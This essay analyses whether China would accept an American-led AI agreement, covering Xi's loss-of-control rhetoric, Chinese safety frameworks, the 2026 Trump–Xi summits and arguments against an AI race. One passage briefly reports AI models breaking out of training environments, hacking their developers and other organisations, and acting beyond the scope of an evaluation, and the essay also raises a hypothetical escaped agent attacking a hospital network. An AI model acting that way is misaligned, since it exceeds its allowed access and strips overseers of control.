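The benefits on offer would be larger too. People in the 1940s hoped for cheap electricity and new medicines from atomic energy, but its economic value was still unclear. AI is already used throughout the economy, and a country cut off from the best systems could lose far more than one that had to burn coal instead of using nuclear power. But China can already get many of these benefits from its own models.

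The later deal also looks harder than the nuclear cases because China already has hundreds of nuclear weapons and could threaten retaliation long after falling behind in AI, whereas the Soviet Union had none when it rejected the Baruch Plan. An American lead in AI may also be harder to prove than the bomb, which the world had seen work at Hiroshima. Aschenbrenner is counting on China to give in once it knows it has lost, but Stalin kept working on a bomb even though he knew the Americans already had one.

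Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference, which could make China either more or less willing to settle. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so China could be fairly safe with a small arsenal. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops adding much security. A China that had fallen far behind could not protect itself by building a modest system and stopping there, which gives it more reason to settle. But settling would mean living with an American advantage that kept growing.

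## Does Beijing fear what the deal would prevent, and want what it offers?

Fear of the weapon does not seem to have decided any of those older cases, and the governments that signed wanted something from the United States. China could differ on both points. Its leaders talk about losing control of AI more than they used to, so concern may have some influence on whether Beijing accepts a deal. But Chinese companies have bought few of the American chips that Washington lets them buy, which suggests that Beijing may not value the offer highly.

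### What Xi Jinping has said

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had used nearly the same words at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

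Xi risked little with either remark, because Washington was unlikely to ask him to sign anything demanding. Trump's dislike of AI rules was well known, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same day, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC* (2026) presented AI to the region's other leaders as an engine of growth and urged them to apply it broadly.

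Xi discussed the risks at more length in July, in a speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He asked for early warning and emergency response systems, and for measures "to forestall loss of control". He also objected to "placing one country's security over that of others". He was probably complaining about export controls, but he could raise the same objection to the later deal.

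Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, that this was Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI. She is not sure that Chinese leaders share the fear, common among AI safety researchers abroad, that AI systems could have different goals from their makers. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" in AI, so a Chinese official could use the phrase for a system that escapes its operators or for a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen Square.

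Xi's warnings to Chinese audiences are better evidence, because his listeners may slow AI work in response. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) calls this a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". In January he told Party leaders that China must not let new technology "spiral out of control", though he also compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). In 2025 he had spoken of "unprecedented risks", the Indian newspaper Mint reports. The Politburo held a study session on AI that April, its first since 2018, according to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*.

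These warnings have a small downside for Xi, because an official who takes them seriously may delay a project that would have brought growth. But an official who wants to go ahead can find plenty of encouragement in the same speeches.

### What officials have written down

In September 2026 China's internet regulator warned about the dangers of losing control of AI and of using it in biology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. That month the country's main AI standards committee issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

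Loss of control became much more prominent in version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025. The original 2024 version already described AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize power from humans. Version 2.0 added a principle about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said on the regulator's website that the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the "long-term survival of humanity", China Daily reported.

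In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in China's upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. But the framework's remedies are weaker than its warnings, and the government gave up little by issuing it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" rather than a law, and the second does not bind companies either.

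Other official bodies disagree about how urgent the danger is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that experts at the World Internet Conference, which is close to the regulator, proposed emergency protocols under which countries would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying dangerous models. It also reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a visit to the Shanghai conference in July 2026, concludes that Chinese regulators still focus on information security and political content, and much less on catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes control.

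The government has also put AI in its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But people familiar with its thinking told Mint that it doesn't want to regulate too much, because that could leave China in second place. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that Chinese leaders hadn't made up their minds about it yet.

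### Scientists and companies

Some of China's best-connected scholars have gone much further. Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and has chaired a national committee on AI governance, wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They argued that governments must be ready to halt AI development if a system shows worrying capabilities. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and signed an American-organized statement with the same message.

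A Chinese scholar who embarrassed the government on a sensitive subject could lose their career. Neither man seems to have suffered, so the Party evidently tolerates their view and may find it useful. Xue is one of the senior scholars behind China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this body mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models at home. The two scholars' warnings are probably sincere, but neither decides policy. Gao Wen, who also advises the state, thinks development should come first.

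Chinese companies say less about catastrophe, and Anthropic noted that few had published any safety evaluations by 2025. None of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, though compliance was uneven elsewhere too. DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments. The state-backed Shanghai lab did more, publishing a plan for managing frontier risks and the results of its own tests.

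The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave a failing grade to DeepSeek, but also to the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. A company's poor safety practice is therefore weak evidence of what its government thinks.

Asia Society reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than as research worth doing for its own sake. Several people in China blamed American chip limits, which they said left labs with fewer resources for testing. That may be true, but anyone who wants the chips also has a reason to say it.

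The companies have recently begun to accept small costs. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had set up a safety department, and Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Staged releases delay some revenue, and refusing to help hackers loses a few customers. But in May Concordia had found that safeguards against misuse were improving in the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. So the companies may be making the least progress on the danger that Xi had begun to name.

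State testing is expanding as well. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* says a major state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a state think tank invited companies to register for this year's tests. Companies can ignore an invitation without penalty, so it would be stronger evidence of Beijing's concern if a Chinese lab failed such a test and had to hold back a product.

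### How much is the talk worth?

A country that is behind loses nothing by praising restraint, because the country ahead will either slow down or look reckless. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because an insincere speaker can make them as easily as a sincere one.

Such talk should change your mind only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Beijing is seriously worried about AI. You expect a worried government to call for human control 95% of the time, and an unworried one that is behind to do so 80% of the time. Hearing the call should then raise your estimate only to 54%. If Beijing instead delayed its best model for months because of a safety test, which you would expect from 40% of worried governments and 5% of unworried ones, your estimate should rise from 50% to 89%.

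Some Americans with experience of China doubt that it takes AI safety talks seriously. Hart, an expert quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), said that China had used talks under President Biden primarily "to gather information about the United States". Beijing often sent diplomats without technical expertise, and Hart will take the talks as serious if it starts sending technical experts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rates China's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments as "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

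Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives a counterexample. In 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even this seemingly easy agreement took more than a year to negotiate, Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to distance itself somewhat from an important partner. That was a real but small sacrifice, and in return China got protection from an accidental nuclear war without having to give up any AI research.

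The timing of Xi's warnings is also some evidence that they are more than rhetoric. If Beijing praised restraint only because it was behind, it would probably have done so most when it was furthest behind. But Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, writes that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. Lu allows that the change could be opportunistic, since a government that wants to lead on AI has to address other countries' worries.

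If Lu is right, a two-year American lead could make the later deal harder to reach. It would push Chinese models away from the frontier again, and Beijing might worry less about them just when Washington wanted it to stop advancing them. Beijing could still fear the American systems, but the deal would not limit those.

Actions that require China to give something up would be closer to the evidence the United States would need before trusting an agreement. China could let foreign inspectors into a data center or use scarce chips for safety research. It could also keep its strongest models from being publicly downloaded, because nobody can recall a model after others have copies.

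Beijing has at least discussed the last of these. Officials have been holding closed meetings since June about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. By late October China had new AI export controls, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open release. Chinese companies would lose users abroad under such restrictions, but Arcesati points out that Beijing might want the restrictions to stop know-how from leaking. A government that regarded AI purely as a prize would have the same reason to keep its best models at home.

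### Does China want American AI?

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip the country could buy with a license. He said the Chinese were trying to build their own chips and were "probably many years behind", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

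Bessent had a policy to defend. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) notes that Congress had just released information about the approved sales. A low number of orders suited him, since it meant the approvals had done little to help China. But the officials who reported small shipments in July described much the same situation.

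The obvious explanation is that Beijing has been holding its companies back. It made them ask permission before buying, and sellers probably wouldn't have sought licenses for millions of chips if no Chinese company had wanted them. Beijing may have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei, or feared that Washington would cut off the supply once Chinese labs relied on it, as it did with the H20 in 2025. It could also have been bargaining for a better chip. Whatever the reason, China was giving up computing power that its labs badly needed.

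Another explanation for the few orders is that Chinese companies had a better option. Until November they could rent large amounts of computing power from data centers abroad, some of which had newer American chips than the H200. If so, the few orders show little reluctance to depend on American technology. The new licensing rule will help settle this. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in the same interview that "the remote access has been curtailed". If H200 orders rise over the next few months, renting was probably a large part of the reason they had been low. If they stay low while Chinese labs delay their models, Beijing is giving up a lot for self-reliance.

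China wanted its own technology before the chip dispute began. A speaker on Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* says people in China have hoped for 15 years to develop an alternative to American technology that would catch on abroad. Under the later deal, Beijing would have to give up this hope just as Chinese models were succeeding.

Dependence on American chips is also easier to accept than the dependence the later deal would involve. Washington can't take back an ordinary chip once it is installed in Shanghai, but a Chinese hospital that used an American model over the internet could lose access overnight. A government that hesitates to buy the chips will probably be even more reluctant to rely on the models. Beijing has no obvious reason to refuse benefits it could keep, such as the design of a new cancer drug, so American strategists would do better to put those at the center of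 the offer.

Chinese companies do use American AI when it helps them build their own, by distilling American models or renting American chips. People in China complained to Asia Society about export controls and said they wanted Washington to take Chinese companies off its trade blacklists. They want the means to compete, which they would have to give up under the later deal.

### China's own offer

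Xi has been offering other countries something like Amodei's carrot. In his July keynote, he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programs over five years, AI cooperation centers with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already described AI as an "international public good".

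Twenty-nine countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that month, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Cronin and Lai write in *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that Indonesia, which usually tries to stay out of the rivalry, quickly endorsed the initiative. They fear that countries which build on Chinese AI will come to depend on it and give Beijing lasting political leverage.

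The promises are modest. Five thousand training places over five years come to 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight per country if China shared them evenly among 130 countries. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes in DigiChina's collection that China's earlier attempts to start technology organizations haven't been very successful. She considers this one more attractive than most but wants to see a broader range of countries join.

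The free models matter more. Companies have commercial reasons to release them, such as attracting investors' attention and not having enough chips to serve many customers themselves, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. The state benefits as well. The Jamestown Foundation argues that open models enlarge the market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. Schaefer sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and thinks Xi isn't ready to abandon open release despite the safety concerns.

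Washington has been recruiting too. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that 35 countries signed an American declaration on AI as part of Pax Silica, the U.S. coalition for chip and AI supply chains. But Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expects much of the rest of the world to lean toward Chinese open models, now that Washington's sudden export controls on Anthropic's models have made more countries want their own AI. An official from the United Arab Emirates, which attended the Pax Silica event, said his country wanted "strategic autonomy".

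This rivalry weakens an important part of the entente strategy, Amodei's expectation that China would accept terms once almost everybody else had joined the coalition and left it isolated. If dozens of countries use Chinese models, China will not be isolated and will lose less by refusing the deal. It would also have more to lose by accepting, because if it stopped frontier development, it would soon have only outdated models to share.

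### Which picture fits?

| | Willing to depend on others | Unwilling to depend on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Fearful** | Seeks limits and uses American AI | Seeks limits and builds its own AI |
| **Indifferent** | Uses American AI and ignores the danger | Builds its own AI and mentions the danger when that is useful |

The evidence best fits a China that is worried, rather than fearful, and unwilling to depend on others. Xi's warnings to Party leaders and scientists, the successive frameworks and the recent caution of some companies are hard to explain if nobody in power cares about the danger. But none of this shows that Beijing would give up much to avoid a catastrophe. China could also be indifferent to the danger and want to look responsible, which would explain many of the same actions.

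China gives up computing power to be self-reliant, which strengthens the evidence that it is unwilling to depend on others. It could still change its mind if its own chips fell short of expectations and the American lead grew. Until then, its worry about AI may only offset the low value it places on the offer. In the earlier example, Beijing gave the United States an even chance of keeping its word, so an offer worth 40 counted for only 20, and a China with no worry about AI would settle once its chance of catching up fell to 33%. If the offer were worth only 20, it would count for 10, and a worry worth another 10 would bring the threshold back to 33%.

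## What did the Trump–Xi talks of 2026 show about bargaining from a lead?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled much of the AI discussion for the American side, thinks Beijing was willing to talk because the United States is ahead. In May he told CNBC that China was "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced AI industry, according to AFP's *Bessent to CNBC*. Lawder reported that he also doubted there would be any AI talks if China were leading. If he is right, the American lead has already helped bring about talks, which is part of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei expected.

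The talks are only a partial test of bargaining from a lead, because none of the public terms would require China to limit frontier AI development. But they show what China would agree to while it was some months behind the US, and they give some evidence about why it joined the talks.

### Three summits

At their meeting in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, the first since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent was more specific, announcing a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that two months later the governments had still given few details of the talks.

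On 20 September, during trade talks in New York, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi met Trump at the White House four days later. Afterwards, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

The two governments describe these terms almost identically, and neither defines an incident, but they use different names for the technology. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Trump administration now uses that name for AI in general, not only for systems far more capable than people. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight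 deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement about the name. Both governments promise the "next exchange" in or by November, so they apparently counted the talks in New York as the first.

The leaders' own remarks were further apart, and each government described the other as closer to its own view than the other's words suggest. Hours before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. According to the Chinese account, Xi told him that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and Trump called for more cooperation on AI. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes both the post and the Chinese account, and notes that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

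After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American side reported two further agreements. Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes neither agreement and reports only Xi's appeal to guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control.

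Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but probably not the second. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

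Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen. A promise about AI and weapons would have fit naturally there, since all three countries have large nuclear forces, but *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its themes as United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the old vow never to fight a nuclear war. The three leaders promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

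Trump and Xi are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

| Term | Who announced it | What it leaves open | What it might cost China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | The agenda | Almost nothing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | What counts as an incident | Some secrecy after an accident |
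| Protocol on non-state groups | Bessent | Its contents | Possibly the free release of its strongest models |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | What "minimum" means | Unknown |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent | Which decisions, and how to check | Some automation of its armed forces |

The terms that both governments announced are the ones that require the least of China. The protocol could have required much more, because anyone, including a criminal, can download the best Chinese models. But the Chinese list of September's results does not include the protocol.

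### Was it the lead that brought China to the table?

The American lead cannot easily explain the timing. The United States has been ahead since at least 2023, so if a lead were enough to make China negotiate, it should have been negotiating all along. The lead had not obviously grown by May 2026 either, and Graylin thinks it has shrunk.

The two countries had held official talks on AI before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to them in November 2023. Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, helped lead the American team. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The meeting produced no joint statement, and there was no second round. By Graylin's figures, the American lead was probably larger then than it is now, yet those talks were less productive than the 2026 talks.

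Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi reached their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. It was narrower than the military pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, but both governments reported it. It also restricted both sides equally, and neither had to admit to being behind to accept it. Sullivan's account of the negotiation does not suggest that an American lead in AI led to the agreement.

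A defender of Bessent could reply that China would not talk if it were ahead, but that being behind is not enough reason for it to talk. That would fit both the failure in Geneva and the summits of 2026, but it is very hard to test because China has never led.

Another problem with Bessent's remark about a leading China is that it suggests the country in front has little reason to talk. The United States was in front, yet Stan reports that it proposed the alert system. Bessent does give a reason the leader might want talks. He said in May that Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and "then roll those out to the world". If the lead gave Washington that kind of influence, you would expect American standards in the agreements, but the published AI terms contain none. In May, the White House even adopted Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability" for the relationship,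 as The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) points out.

The release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April explains the timing better. Mythos had unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks, and Chow writes that it increased high-level concern about AI in both countries. By the time of the Beijing summit a month later, banks were rushing to fix weaknesses that Mythos had exposed, and Bessent expected similar jumps from Google and OpenAI.

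Mythos counts only partly against Bessent, though, because it was an American model that China did not have. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to it, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. If Chinese officials were alarmed because the United States had a cyberweapon they lacked, the lead helped bring them into talks. If they were worried about hackers, they would have had much the same reason to talk even if Mythos had come from Beijing. They probably had both motives. But a government that talks because it is behind may mainly want to find out what the other side has, and may not be ready to accept limits.

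The summer gave both countries more reasons to worry. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organizations that month. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes these cases. In May Bessent had talked mostly about criminals getting hold of powerful models, but by September he was concentrating on a channel for incidents. The subject of the talks changed as the dangers did, while the lead stayed roughly the same, which is fairly good evidence that shared fears shaped the agenda.

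The two governments' fears of non-state groups may have overlapped less than it seems. An American official who worries about criminals using AI is partly worried about free Chinese models. In November Bessent said the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. China might well want to keep Mythos away from criminals and still refuse to restrict its own models.

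Trade explains much of the form the talks took. Bessent and He Lifeng are trade negotiators, and they discussed AI at a meeting about tariffs. By September the two governments were also arranging tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and extending a trade truce to 10 January 2027. A dialogue on AI let both leaders announce another success while giving up almost nothing. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

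But there is little sign that either side traded AI restraint for something else. The Board of Trade, which the two countries created after the May summit, seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* notes that this leaves AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". Washington announced the November chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, yet Xi met Trump and spoke warmly of relations. If China had been talking mainly to get chips, it would have had good reason to stop then.

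Real concern in Beijing may also have contributed. Xi's warnings to Chinese scientists and Party leaders suggest some worry about AI, and a worried government would want an incident channel whether it was ahead or behind. The talks add little to that evidence, because a government with no worries could have accepted the same terms. Hart's test was whether Beijing would send technical experts, and a vice-premier responsible for trade led the Chinese side in September's talks.

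Chinese state media and commentators give the opposite explanation to Bessent's. According to Asia Times (2026), they say Washington asked for the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Both governments would like their citizens to believe that the other side came because it was losing, so neither explanation is very credible without independent evidence.

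The lead probably mattered mostly through Mythos, which gave China something to ask about. Events and trade diplomacy explain why the talks happened in 2026 and what they covered. This supports the entente strategy much less than Bessent's explanation would if it were right.

### The request that Washington never made

The 2026 terms include no request that China cancel a training run, cap its computing power or delay a model, let alone stop frontier development, as the later deal would require. So the talks do not show whether China would refuse such a request or whether a larger lead would make it agree.

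Washington did not want a limit for itself either. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen Trump said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it, even as he described his agreement with Xi on guardrails. A Chinese official who heard these statements would have had little reason to think that the United States would offer to stop together with China.

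Bessent's explanation could also postpone such an offer indefinitely. If China talks because the United States is ahead, success in the talks becomes a reason to stay ahead. In November he again urged American labs to keep their lead, while insisting that competition would not affect the military pledge. Aschenbrenner has a point at which he would stop and bargain, but Bessent has not said how large a lead would be enough or what he would ask for once the United States had it.

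A better test would be to ask China to give something up. Washington could propose, for example, that neither country release models above some level of hacking skill for free download. China would lose more than the United States, because its companies depend more on free release. If Beijing refused while it was close behind and agreed after the November chip rule had widened the gap, that would be evidence that a lead produces concessions. But this limit would also apply to the United States, and the later deal would not offer China that.

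### Is the dialogue worth having?

American opinion on the talks does not divide neatly by party. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the two leading countries needed to discuss the "parameters" of AI so that there could be some international agreement. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

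Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who worked on export controls in Beijing, supports talks because they reveal information, which is almost the same reason Blumenthal fears them. She said at an Asia Society event in July that talks show the United States where Chinese AI is going, what has succeeded or failed, and where it is vulnerable. But China can learn from them too. If the United States is ahead, it has more technical secrets to lose, although it also knows less than it would like about what Chinese labs are doing.

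The choice of subject could reduce this risk. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Both countries could benefit from a test for whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. But such methods can be sensitive, because anyone who learns a tester's best way of drawing out a dangerous ability can use it too. The delegations could share general procedures and keep the most revealing test questions to themselves.

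The German Marshall Fund expected little from the September summit, because past engagement had mostly produced frustration and the two countries have different priorities, politics and business models. It still thought talks could prepare for serious coordination later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Analysts made a similar point to CBS News, whose *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that some thought the AI talks might matter more in the long run than the tariff truce. In May, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) had called the long-term prospects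 for cooperation "promising".

The incident channel has the clearest practical use. If an AI agent from a Chinese lab escaped during a test and broke into an American hospital network, American officials would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether China had attacked them. A call from Beijing might persuade them to wait, especially if Beijing called before they had traced the intrusion and shared records of what the agent had done. Without those records the call would be less useful, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

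The governments would also have to use the channel, which would mean admitting that one of their companies had lost control of a model and perhaps revealing what the model could do. China has ignored such channels before. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defense ministers. A shared definition of an incident would make silence harder to excuse, but on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

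## If China would agree later, why not seek an agreement now?

The United States has never asked China to limit frontier development, and supporters of a later deal would not ask until America was far ahead. Critics reply that waiting gains little, because whatever might persuade China to stop later, and to prove that it had stopped, could also help both countries avoid the race.

### The critics' case

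Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that reaching powerful AI first would not end the competition, because China could still reach it a year later. His example was AI that can disrupt American nuclear command and control. Even if China's version rarely worked and America's was better, Washington would not want China to have it. So the United States might need China never to build such AI, and would need to confirm that China had stopped trying. China has the same interest in what the United States builds.

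Washington would therefore need verification even if it won the race. Adler notes that researchers have done very little work on how a country can prove that it is not building something. If they solved this problem, the two governments could use the solution before the race ended. He also thinks it might take a dominant lead to make China yield, and that the United States could stay ahead without ever getting one.

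Adler is convincing about the tools, but an early agreement would have more drawbacks for Washington than a later one. Only China would have to open its data centers under the later deal, whereas a mutual limit would bring Chinese inspectors into American ones too, where they might learn valuable secrets. Missing a violation for a few months would also be much more dangerous for a country that is eight months ahead than for one that is two years ahead.

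In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thinks companies are closer to building AI that matches people at essentially all mental work than to knowing how to control it.

Tegmark proposes that governments start with national safety standards for AI rather than a treaty. They would set these standards to protect their own citizens, as they already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any "tool AI" that met the standards, but could not develop AI that they might be unable to control. He would require numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, which must fail less than once in a million hours. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they would have a reason to harmonize them and to make other countries adopt them.

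This plan needs very little trust between the two governments, but both have to believe that advanced AI is dangerously hard to control. If Beijing didn't believe this, it would have no reason of its own to ban the technology. In a reply to the essay, a reader suggests that the main disagreement is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent dictatorship. Amodei and Aschenbrenner take both dangers seriously, but they expect democracies to keep control of advanced AI if they build it first.

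*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind racing and argues that they make the race a mistake. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both are true, the paper argues, racing creates three dangers.

The first is war, since China might attack an American project that could defeat its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman think China would hold back only if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know how advanced the project was, or thought it could still win. If China did not understand superintelligence, the United States would have no reason to race it. The United States is unlikely to keep its progress secret, because the project would need huge data centers. And if China thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave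 any time for safety. This is a serious problem for a two-stage strategy, because the large lead meant to provide time for safety would also give China a reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of AI. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. But a sudden leap would leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the resulting AI.

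The third is that whoever ran the system would have the same overwhelming advantage at home. Katzke and Futerman are worried about American democracy, but the Communist Party should worry too, since a general or company that controlled superintelligence could overthrow it. So even a Chinese government indifferent to AI catastrophe would have reason to fear a war or a coup.

### Is it a trust dilemma?

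Many people who think the race is dangerous also think it is unavoidable, because each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. According to the article, all countries share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so a government will race even if catastrophe is likely, because certain defeat looks worse.

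Katzke and Futerman believe the US and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these numbers, neither side needs much trust. Suppose the United States puts the chance that China will hold back at *t*. Holding back is worth 10*t* to the United States and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so holding back is better whenever *t* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

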